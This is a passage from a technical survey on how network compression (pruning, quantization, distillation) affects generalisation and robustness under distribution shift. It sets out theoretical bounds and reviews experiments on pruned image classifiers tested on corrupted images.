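The limits are much looser for large networks. If a class contains two classifiers that agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch, half the divergence between photographs and sketches is 1, the largest possible value, and the bound is useless. A class that can fit almost any labelling is likely to contain such a pair. Calculating λ would also take labelled data from the new source, which an engineer worried about unfamiliar inputs usually lacks. Partovi Nia and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the bound, from 2006, and conclude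 that bounds of this type are often vacuous and hard to check in practice.

### The argument that smaller is safer

The upper bound on the generalisation gap falls with VC dimension, and the divergence term in the Ben-David bound cannot increase when the class shrinks. These results partly support the argument that a smaller network has a smaller generalisation gap and should therefore be more reliable.

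Dwork and colleagues link capacity more directly to unfamiliar data. In their setting, a learner receives data from several domains and must do well on nearly all the other domains in the same family. Their algorithm picks the classifier whose worst error on the training domains is lowest. To find how many training domains this takes, they extend the idea of shattering from points to whole domains. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every subset, it contains a classifier with error below τ − α on each domain in the subset and above τ on every other domain in the set, where τ is the error the learner can tolerate and α is a margin. The size of the largest shattered set determines the number of training domains required, up to logarithmic factors. For a class of VC dimension d, that size is at most of the order of d · log(1/α).

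A smaller class may therefore require fewer training domains, which is an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. However, the guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class. If every classifier in the small class errs on at least 30% of the inputs in some domain, the best error the theorem can guarantee is slightly above 30%. Shrinking a class can raise this floor but never lower it, and the same is true of λ. The theorem also requires many training domains, but most compressed networks learn from one source, and the PACS image benchmark has only four styles. With so few domains, a limit proportional to a VC dimension in the thousands or millions guarantees nothing.

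The optimistic argument includes only the terms that fall as capacity shrinks and omits those that rise. It would work if the smaller class still contained a classifier that does well on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and compression found it.

### The capacity-gap argument

The pessimistic argument comes from research on distillation. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, used capacity to explain when a student should learn better from a teacher than from plain labels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, adapted their reasoning to teachers and students of different sizes. Writing C_T and C_S for the capacities of the teacher's and the student's class, and n for the number of examples, the two steps are

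teacher's error − lowest achievable error ≤ ε_T + O(C_T / n),

student's error − teacher's error ≤ ε_G + O(C_S / n^a),

where a is between ½ and 1 and depends on how fast the student learns. ε_T is the part of the error that remains because no classifier in the teacher's class is perfect. ε_G is the part that remains because no classifier in the student's class reproduces the teacher exactly. A larger teacher has a smaller ε_T, but the distance to the student grows and ε_G rises with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enlarging the teacher should help the student at first and then hurt it.

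They tested this with the base and large versions of BERT, a Google language model. The large version has about three times as many weights. The scores below are averages over several tasks from GLUE, a set of English-language tests. The base teacher scored 86.7 and the large one 88.3.

| Student | Taught by BERT-base | Taught by BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| 4 layers | 83.4 | 83.2 |
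| 3 layers | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| 4 layers, with a teacher assistant | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| 3 layers, with extra parameters | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The better teacher produced a better student at six layers but a worse one at four and three layers. Differences of a few tenths of a point could come from chance variation between training runs. But Zhang and colleagues also compared five earlier distillation methods, including the one in the first three rows. With very small students, the larger teacher gave a worse result in all five, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

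The last two rows help to explain why. The "extra parameters" are additional copies of part of each layer, and the network uses only one copy for each word. They raise the student's capacity with almost no extra computation, and the larger teacher is again the better one when they are added, which supports the capacity explanation. A teacher assistant is a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. The four-layer student of BERT-large gained 0.8 points from one with no change to its architecture, so the four-layer class must have contained a better student than direct distillation found. At least some of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of learning from a much larger teacher, rather than from a limit on what the student could represent.

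A student can also fail when it has the same capacity as its teacher. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-target Divergence Hypothesis*, applied similar bounds to students that receive a different kind of input from their teachers, such as images instead of audio. In a simulation, they gave the teacher and student the same architecture and gradually increased the difference between their inputs. The teacher's accuracy stayed stable while the student's fell considerably.

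The GLUE tests do not settle the question about unfamiliar inputs, because they measure scores on the development sets of the tasks that the students were trained for. The theory does not settle it either, because ε_G describes how well a student can copy its teacher on data like the training data. A student can match its teacher fairly closely on such data and poorly elsewhere. In the example of cows and camels, a student that follows the background agrees with a teacher that follows the shape on 90.5% of the in-domain photographs, but on only 50% of the others. A student may also do better than its teacher on the new source if the teacher relies on the background and the student is too small to learn to do the same.

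The argument also has a logical gap. Zhang and colleagues assume that ε_G grows with the difference in capacity, which is most of what they set out to explain. They then compare upper bounds and infer that the errors will differ in the same way.

### How compression chooses a network

A network whose error is at most 50% may still be better than one whose error is at most 30%, because an upper bound doesn't predict the actual error. Both capacity arguments hold only if the actual errors rise and fall with their bounds, and the theorems don't imply that they do.

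Even a tight bound for the small class would describe compression poorly, because compression doesn't search that class for its best member. Suppose the dense parent for the cow-and-camel task uses three cues: head shape, leg shape and background. Each is right 95% of the time in the training source. In the new source, the shape cues stay at 95% but the background drops to 50%. The parent takes a vote in which each shape cue has a weight of 1 and the background has a weight of 1.5. If the cues err independently, the parent misclassifies 0.7% of the in-domain photographs and 5% of the out-of-domain ones.

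An engineer now prunes the network to a single weight. In the class of one-cue classifiers, the two that use a shape cue each err on 5% of the photographs in both sources, so the joint error λ of the class is only 10 points. But pruning by absolute size keeps the largest weight, which belongs to the background. The pruned network errs on 5% of the in-domain photographs and 50% of the out-of-domain ones. Pruning therefore adds about 4 points of error on familiar inputs and 45 on unfamiliar ones, although keeping either shape cue would have added none out of domain. Training a one-cue classifier directly might or might not have found a shape cue, since all three cues do equally well on the training source.

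The pruned network's out-of-domain error depended on the parent's weights, but a capacity bound doesn't. If the parent had given a shape cue the largest weight, the same procedure would have produced a network of the same size with an out-of-domain error of 5%. Because the bound doesn't depend on the weights, a pruned network and a same-size control with identical connections belong to the same class and receive the same bound, even if they behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

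Capacity counts for pruned networks can also be too low. They usually treat the small architecture as fixed in advance, whereas an engineer chooses which weights to delete after training on the data. For the MNIST network above, there are about 2^125,000 ways to keep a tenth of the 267,000 weights, far more than the 2^50,000 possible yes-or-no labellings of the training images. The capacity count should cover every network the procedure could have returned. Bounds based on a network's compressed description length, a separate line of theory, account for this choice.

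### Testing the VC estimate on image classifiers

If the optimistic argument held in practice, networks with a higher VC dimension would show larger gaps. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested VC dimension and about 40 other measures that might predict how well a network performs on new data. They trained image classifiers of three architectures on CIFAR-10 in nearly 13,000 runs, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They then tested the networks on clean images and on two altered versions of the test set, one with corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) and one with sequences of slightly changing images (CIFAR-10-P).

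Nobody can calculate the exact VC dimension of such networks, so Nakai and colleagues used a formula for an upper limit on it. To see whether a measure predicted the gap, they compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. A pair scored +1 if the network with the higher measure also had the larger gap, −1 if it had the smaller gap, and 0 for a tie. They then averaged the scores over all the groups of networks, so a result of +1 would mean perfect agreement.

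Only one architecture, called Network in Network, came in several sizes, with a depth setting of 2 or 8 and a width setting of 2 or 8. For this architecture, the VC estimate scored as follows:

| Gap | Score of the VC estimate |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy minus clean test accuracy | −0.05 |
| Clean test accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images | −0.17 |
| Clean test accuracy minus accuracy on perturbed images | −0.20 |

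All three scores are negative, so networks with more capacity tended to have smaller gaps, and the tendency was stronger on altered images than on clean ones. The scores probably understate this tendency, because many of the comparisons varied something other than size. That leaves the VC estimate unchanged, so those comparisons count as zero. Counting the weights gave almost identical scores, so the more elaborate VC formula added little.

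This result contradicts the optimistic argument for these networks, but it doesn't show that lower capacity causes a larger gap. The larger networks may have been more accurate, and higher accuracy alone often narrows the gap in percentage points. The test also covers only four sizes of one architecture and only artificial changes to small images.

Nakai and colleagues also tested each measure as a way of choosing a network before seeing any altered images. In this part of the study, the gap was training accuracy minus accuracy on altered images, so a poor network could have a small gap by doing badly on both. Within each group of candidates, they picked the network with the lowest VC estimate and scored its gap from 0 for the best in the group to 1 for the worst. The average score was 0.35, compared with 0.39 for a random choice, and the margins of error overlapped. The best measure, which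 combines how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed with how far the weights moved during training, scored 0.13.

The VC estimate was bound to do poorly here because the other two architectures had a fixed size, so all their candidates had the same estimate even though their gaps differed. A measure of capacity can't separate two networks of the same shape, such as those an engineer compares when two pruning methods leave the same number of weights in each layer. Nakai and colleagues also trained every network directly at its final size, so their results cover same-size controls but no compressed networks.

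## Theory of compressible and oversized networks

Compression directly affects bounds based on description length, because they depend on how many bits it takes to write down the trained network. Capacity bounds depend on every classifier the architecture could produce. Other theory studies networks with far more weights than they need, and some of it covers changes in the data source.

### The Occam bound

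The simplest description-length bound takes its name from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The proof has three steps.

1. Pick one classifier before looking at any data. Its training error is an average of n independent outcomes (1 for a mistake, 0 for a right answer), and the expected value of each outcome is the classifier's error on new in-domain data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error on new data exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²).
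2. Now take every classifier that a file of b bits can describe. There are at most 2^b of them, so the probability that any of them exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most 2^b · exp(−2nε²).
3. Set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list then satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The file format has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, but training can then choose any classifier that the format can describe. For 50,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the formula gives these limits:

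| Network | Bits | Limit on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million weights at 32 bits | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |
| 1 million weights at 4 bits | 4,000,000 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 remaining weights, 4 bits each plus 4 for the position | 800,000 | 2.4 |
| Any network | 144,000 | 1.0 |
| Any network | 1,400 | 0.1 |

The first three limits are above 1, so they are vacuous. The bound becomes informative at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. For a network with a million weights, that is one bit for every seven weights, or a compression ratio of about 220.

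The Occam bound accounts for the engineer's choice of which weights to keep, because the file in the third row must include their positions.

### Useful bounds from extreme compression

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, proposed a reason why trained networks can sometimes shrink this far. They added random noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the input, and it faded quickly as it passed through the later layers. If the error from compressing a layer behaves like random noise, it should fade too, and the layer can tolerate heavy compression.

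Their algorithm replaces each weight matrix with a short list of its products with random matrices. They estimate that one layer of 2.4 million weights needs only about 23,000 numbers, or 1%, but that an early layer would need more than four times as many numbers as it has weights. These estimates leave out constants and factors that depend on depth. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) lists the resulting bound as vacuous even for handwritten digits.

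Zhou and colleagues used ordinary compression tools to get useful limits on a network's error. They pruned 98.5% of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5, a digit classifier, and stored the rest with 4-bit codes, producing an 8.1-kilobyte file. The network also tolerated small random changes to its weights, so some of the precision in the file was unnecessary, and subtracting it left an effective size of 6.23 kilobytes. At that size, with 60,000 training images, the Occam formula limits the gap between training error and error on new digits to about 54 percentage points. A tighter version of the argument, from a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, limited the error on new digits to 46%.

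Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed much harder by changing how the network trains. They start from random weights θ₀ and allow only changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. The file needs to store only w, because a random seed fixed in advance reproduces θ₀ and P. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. That takes about 9,800 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

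| Data set | Error bound, Zhou and colleagues | Error bound, Lotfi and colleagues | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 99.9% |

The supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* repeats the CIFAR-10 calculation with ordinary pruning in place of the short list. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 52% sparsity, the compressed file still took up 57.8 kilobytes, and the bound on error was 100%. A pruned network can therefore work well in practice and still be far too large for this theory to give a useful guarantee.

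The bounds are also loose for the networks they cover. For a network compressed to 1.2 kilobytes, the Occam formula limits the gap to 26 points, so an error bound of 58.2% implies that the compressed network gets about a third of its own training images wrong. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, argues that such a bound may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than explain why the original network works on new data. Lotfi and colleagues found that their bound gets worse for very large networks, although larger networks tend to have lower error in practice.

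The link between compression and memorisation has better support. Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the labels replaced at random. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, and removing half their weights had almost no effect on training accuracy. When more weights were removed, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster. A counting argument predicts this result. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that reproduces them must store about as much information as the labels contain.

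### Trading a smaller gap for higher training error

The error of a compressed network on new in-domain data is its training error plus its generalisation gap. Compression usually raises the first and may lower the second. Bu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression*, put both effects into one bound. If the compressed weights keep an amount of information R about the original weights, then under the best possible compression

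loss on new data − original network's training loss ≤ √(2σ²R/n) + D(R),

where σ measures how much the loss varies between examples and D(R) is the smallest increase in training loss achievable with that much information. The first term falls as R shrinks, and the second rises.

For a linear model with d weights, they show that D(R) is at most a constant times exp(−2R/d), so each bit removed per weight multiplies this limit by four. Going from 4 bits per weight to 2 lowers the first term by 29% and multiplies the second by 16. The total can still fall if the second term starts out tiny.

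*Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2021), the journal version of this work, reports a digit experiment in which the compressed network had a lower loss on new digits than the original until it was compressed to about 6% of its original size in bits. The theorem alone couldn't have established this because it gives only an upper bound, and Bu and colleagues say that a matching lower bound appears difficult to construct.

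### The step that fails under a distribution shift

All of these results concern new data from the training source. The first step of the Occam proof relies on this. It compares the training error with its own expected value, and that expected value equals the error on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. For data from another source, the same argument gives

out-of-domain error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) + out-of-domain gap.

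The last term is the quantity in question, and neither a shorter file nor more training data limits it. In the cow and camel example, the shape rule and the background rule have the same in-domain error, and a single bit can specify which one a classifier uses. With 50,000 photographs, the Occam bound limits the gap to 0.6 points for both rules, but the background rule makes ten times as many errors as the shape rule on the new source.

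A second weakness of Arora and colleagues' argument is that their theorem limits only the compressed network's error. It requires the compressed network's scores to stay close to the original's on every training input, but they left it to future work to show that the two networks also agree on other inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the guarantee to the original network. But a guarantee for each network on in-domain data doesn't ensure that they agree on out-of-domain data, so the compressed network could match the original on photographs and differ from it on sketches.

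### Larger networks under covariate shift

Theories of oversized networks make exact predictions about unfamiliar inputs, but they rely on very simple models. A network is oversized, or over-parameterised, when it has more than enough weights to fit its training data perfectly. The theories mostly assume covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same.

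Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study a random-feature model. This is a network with one hidden layer in which the weights into that layer keep their random starting values and training fits only the output weights. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose covariance differs between training and test data, and the correct answer is a linear function of the input plus noise. They calculate the exact squared error in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow in proportion.

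The simpler case of ordinary linear regression shows why the shift matters. With d input dimensions, n examples and noise variance σ², the expected error is

σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · average of (r_i/λ_i),

where λ_i is the variance of the training inputs along direction i and r_i is the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. Suppose half the directions have a training variance of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and the test data swap the two. The average is then (0.5/1.5 + 1.5/0.5)/2 = 1.67, compared with 1 without a shift. The model learned little about the directions in which the training data barely varied, and the new source tests it on exactly those. Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another when it puts relatively more weight on such directions.

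Their main results on size hold for networks wider than the number of training examples, trained without regularisation. When the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, error on the shifted data never rises as the network gets wider, and neither does the difference between shifted and unshifted error under a hard shift. The two errors also lie exactly on a straight line as width varies:

shifted error = constant + slope × unshifted error,

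with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. If the slope is 1.5, narrowing the network enough to add 0.02 to its unshifted error adds 0.03 to its shifted error. The smaller network has the larger out-of-domain gap, but its extra loss is a fixed multiple of its in-domain loss. This resembles the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for real classifiers, although those were straight in probits and these are straight in squared error.

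The line bends sharply at widths too small for the network to fit its training data perfectly. Error under a hard shift can rise with width over part of the range if an engineer tunes the regularisation strength on in-domain data, as is usual.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a more worrying conclusion for anyone who tests only on familiar data. They also use a random-feature model, but the correct answers follow a nonlinear rule. The shift adds a random displacement to each input, independent of the input. They assume conditions for benign overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data perfectly and still predicts well on new in-domain data. This is possible because the noise ends up in many minor input directions that hardly overlap from one example to the next.

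As the number of training examples grows, the in-domain error approaches that of the best possible network of its kind. The out-of-domain error doesn't. For the worst shift of strength τ, the excess over the best network is at least a constant times

σ²τ · (p/m + t),

where p is the number of input dimensions, m is the width of the hidden layer, σ² is the noise variance and t is the share of the input variance that lies in the minor directions. Narrowing the hidden layer from 10p to p units raises p/m from 0.1 to 1 while the in-domain excess still tends to zero. In this model, a test on familiar data would show almost no cost from the smaller width, and a test on shifted data could show a substantial one.

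Hao and colleagues' upper limit on out-of-domain error contains the factor p/m + 1, plus a term that doesn't depend on width. When p/m grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the factor rises only from 1.1 to 2, so the theorem doesn't imply that the error grows tenfold. Widening the network therefore removes only part of the extra error. Averaging several separately trained networks has a similar effect.

The assumptions are also very restrictive. One requires the number of input dimensions to be at least the fourth power of the number of examples, so 100 examples would need 100 million dimensions. However, the paper's simulations showed the same trend with only 40 examples and 40 dimensions, as out-of-domain loss fell when the network got wider. The paper also compared photographs with drawings from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, and found that the variances of the image features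 differed greatly between styles, as its model of the shift allows. This comparison doesn't test the assumption that the displacement is independent of the input.

Size protects a network against some covariate shifts but not others, depending on which directions the shift affects. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) finds that more over-parameterisation lets a linear model withstand stronger shifts in the minor directions but does not change its robustness in the few directions that carry the signal. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that benign overfitting can survive a shift if the covariance of the new data meets certain structural conditions.

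### Larger networks and shortcuts

Covariate shift leaves the correct rule unchanged, and the models above contain no misleading cue for a network to learn. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied training data that contain such a cue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men are rare. In Waterbirds, a set of composite images, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. They measured the worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four combinations of label and misleading cue.

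They trained networks of different sizes and gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. Larger networks had lower average error and much higher worst-group error:

| Data set | Best small network, worst-group error | Networks that fit the training data perfectly, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

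The small networks couldn't fit every training image. Relying on the cue would have given them a high loss on the heavily weighted exceptions, so they learned features that work for all groups. The large networks could use the cue for most images and memorise the exceptions, but memorising one blond man in the training set doesn't help a network recognise others.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this choice to training's tendency to find the solution with the smallest weights, which is roughly the one that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training photographs show an animal on the unusual background, and the animal's shape is unclear in 1,000. A network that relies on the background must memorise 500 photographs, while one that relies on shape must memorise 1,000. Description length also favours the background rule, which fails when the backgrounds change, because listing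 500 exceptions among 10,000 photographs takes about 2,900 bits and listing 1,000 takes about 4,700.

They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one true feature, one misleading feature and many noise features it can use to memorise examples. If the imbalance is strong enough and the misleading feature is clear enough, the worst-group error is at least two thirds with many noise features and below one quarter with none. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with at most one exception in about 2,000 examples.

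The harm from network size depends on the data and the training method. In simulations, large networks had lower worst-group error than small ones when the groups were the same size. Without extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size had high worst-group error. Discarding training images until the groups were the same size also reversed the effect of size. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset, with about the same average error.

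Hao and colleagues present their result as a departure from this view, but the two theories describe different shifts. In Hao and colleagues' model, the same rule determines the correct answers in both sources, and an input's displacement is unrelated to its label. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulated data, the cue predicts the correct label for most training examples but the wrong one for the rare groups. A larger network can do better under the first kind of shift and worse under the second, so a study of compression needs to report which kind its test data contain.

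### Training large and then shrinking

These theories compare networks trained directly at different sizes, so they describe the same-size control. Applying them to a compressed network requires a further argument.

The argument holds exactly in one case, where hidden units are deleted at random from a wide random-feature model and the output weights are refit on the original training data. Because the hidden units were random, the pruned model has the same distribution as a narrower model trained from scratch, so the results of Tripuraneni and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues apply to it directly. Under a hard shift, pruning should increase squared error more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, as long as the pruned model still has more hidden units than training examples.

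Engineers rarely delete units at random, and choosing them with the help of data can add a loss that has nothing to do with size. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of two independent inputs, A and B, each with an average of zero, and the parent has learned this exactly. In the training source, A has a variance of 1.5 and B has a variance of 0.5. The new source reverses them. Deleting an input's weight adds a squared error equal to that input's variance:

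| Deleted weight | Added error, familiar data | Added error, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One of the two at random (average) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A method that chooses the deletion that does the least damage on training or calibration data removes B. Removing B does three times as much damage on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, and retraining can't repair this because A carries no information about B.

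Quantization doesn't change the network's width, so the terms that depend on width stay the same. In the same example, rounding each weight by an error of size e adds e² × (1.5 + 0.5) = 2e² on average in both sources. Plain rounding therefore hurts a linear model more on unfamiliar data only if the inputs there vary more overall. A method that chooses the rounding to suit the calibration data can put its larger errors on B, which creates the same problem as in the pruning method.

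Sagawa and colleagues' small networks did well on rare groups because they were small while they were learning. A pruned network starts from a large parent that may already have learned a shortcut, such as identifying an animal by its background. Retraining could teach it to use the animal's shape instead, but only if the loss gives extra weight to the rare groups and the network has become too small to memorise them. Otherwise pruning may remove the memorised exceptions and keep the shortcut. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' experiment with random labels, in which the networks that had memorised most lost training accuracy soonest. If pruning does this, test error on rare groups might hardly change, because the memorised examples never helped with new images. Comparing the pruned network with its dense parent would then show little harm from compression, even though both fail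 on the same inputs.

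## Experiments: pruned image classifiers on corrupted images

Four studies published between 2019 and 2022 tested pruned image classifiers on corrupted images. Two concluded that pruning makes networks more fragile. A third reported pruned networks that handled corrupted images better than dense ones, and a follow-up grouped the corruptions by type to find out when pruning helps.

### Images on which dense and pruned networks disagree

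*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* studies ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, trained on ImageNet with gradual magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights in steps during training. The researchers trained 30 networks from scratch at each sparsity, along with 30 dense ones, to compare groups rather than two networks that might differ by chance. They also rounded the weights of trained networks.

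| Version | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Classes that shifted (of 1,000) | Images with a changed majority answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

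To find the classes that shifted, the researchers subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. An equal drop in accuracy on every class would leave this number unchanged. The researchers used a t-test to check whether it differed between the dense and compressed networks. The table counts a class if a difference that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

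About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass such a test even if compression did nothing, so the counts for 16-bit weights and for 30% sparsity are close to what chance produces. At 90% sparsity, 637 classes shifted relative to the average, far more than chance would produce, though overall accuracy fell by only 4.1 points. Some of these classes gained, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. With 30 networks in each group, the test can detect very small shifts, so a high count doesn't mean the shifts were large. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy fell by 0.4 points at 90% sparsity, and no more than two classes shifted at any sparsity.

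The last column counts what the researchers call pruning identified exemplars. These are test images for which the most common answer among the 30 dense networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks. Neither answer has to be correct, so the method also works on images without labels.

At 90% sparsity, 5,136 test images, about one in ten, were exemplars. Pruning probably didn't cause all of them. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars. Two groups of 30 separately trained networks seem to disagree on about 2,000 images even without compression, which would leave about 3,100 exemplars due to pruning.

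Dense networks classified 39.8% of the exemplars correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. The exemplars are hard partly by definition, because a majority answer changes easily only when the networks were already divided. In a study of what else sets these images apart, 85 volunteers labelled 1,230 images, half of them exemplars, without knowing which were which.

Forty-four percent of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. Exemplars also showed several objects more often (59% versus 40%), and more often had a wrong official label or too little information to determine the right one (20% versus 9%). A changed answer on an image with a wrong label or too little information is weak evidence of harm.

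The researchers conclude that a network uses much of its spare capacity for unusual examples, and that pruning removes this capacity first. Visible corruption was equally common in both groups, at about 14%, so the human study does not show whether pruning makes networks more sensitive to blur or noise, and a separate test was needed to find out.

### Corrupted photographs on several scales

The same researchers tested the pruned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. They mainly report accuracy losses as a percentage of the dense networks' accuracy on the same corruption. At 90% sparsity, the largest loss was 40%, on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. (The loss on shot noise is almost the same in the body of the paper but 30% in the appendix.) The dense networks scored only 42.2% on impulse noise, so the 40% loss is 16.9 percentage points.

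The appendix also gives the accuracies themselves for 12 types of corruption. The table below shows some of them at 90% sparsity, with the accuracy losses calculated on three scales.

| Test images | Dense | Pruned | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Fall in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 | 5.3% | 0.13 |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 | 7.7% | 0.15 |
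| Contrast | 42.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 | 10.1% | 0.11 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9% | 36.9% | 4.0 | 9.8% | 0.10 |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 14.5% | 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.5 | 27.6% | 0.33 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 30.8% | 13.0 | 29.7% | 0.35 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 | 40.1% | 0.47 |

The normalised losses, which are shares of the dense networks' accuracy, make pruning look harmful on every type of corruption. On images with frosted-glass blur, pruning lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points as on ordinary images. That loss is 9.8% of the dense networks' accuracy, almost twice the share lost on ordinary images, only because the dense networks were less accurate on the blurred images.

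On the nine types of corruption other than noise, the pruned networks lost an average of 5.1 points of accuracy, one point more than on ordinary images. The average fall in probits was 0.13, the same as on ordinary images. A general loss of skill would produce this pattern, so for these nine types there is no sign that pruning had any specific effect on unfamiliar inputs.

Pruning hurt accuracy more on noisy images than on images with other corruptions. The pruned networks lost three to four times as many points of accuracy on noisy images as on ordinary ones, and the harm is also larger in probits, in log-odds and as a ratio of error rates. The loss on noisy images grew quickly with sparsity. At 70% sparsity, the networks lost 1.7 points on ordinary images, 2.0 on the nine other corruptions and 3.9 on noise. At 90%, the losses were 4.1, 5.1 and 14.2.

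The researchers also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% for dense networks to 0.36% at 90% sparsity, or from about 67 correct answers to 27, a normalised loss of 60%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses, gives a steadier comparison. It fell by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.2 points on ordinary images, so pruning did some extra harm on ImageNet-A, but far less than the 60% loss suggests.

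### How far a network can shrink

Liebenwein and colleagues pruned six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on Pascal VOC, where the task is to label every pixel of a photograph. They pruned in rounds and repeated the full original training schedule after each round. Two of their four pruning methods delete single weights, and the other two delete whole filters.

The table shows the prune potential when single weights are pruned by size. Prune potential is the highest sparsity that lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The third column shows the average over medium-strength corruptions, and the last shows the corruption with the lowest prune potential.

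| Network and data | Ordinary images | Corrupted images, average | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet22, CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |
| DeeplabV3, Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% |

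VGG16 and WRN16-8 both reach a compression ratio of 50 on ordinary images, but on corrupted images their average prune potential corresponds to a ratio of about 5 for VGG16 and 23 for WRN16-8. Adding random noise to the inputs hardly affected WRN16-8's prune potential. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that the network's width may spread the noise out, and that having few layers leaves less opportunity for the noise to grow.

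A value of 0% means that, under at least one corruption, even the lightest pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. For ResNet20, the noise types came close to 0%, while JPEG compression gave almost the same curve as ordinary images. Part of the fall in prune potential probably comes from the fixed half-point margin, which is stricter on hard images.

The excess-error difference doesn't depend on this margin. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned ResNet20, the difference, averaged over all corruptions, reached a little over 2 points for pruning single weights and 3 points for pruning filters. It generally rose with sparsity, but hardly at all for WRN16-8 and ResNet101. They summarised the rise by fitting a straight line through zero, which would hide a threshold. The ResNet-50 results above suggest a steeper rise at high sparsity. Averaged over the 12 corruptions, the difference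 was 0.8 points at 70% sparsity and a little over 3 points at 90%.

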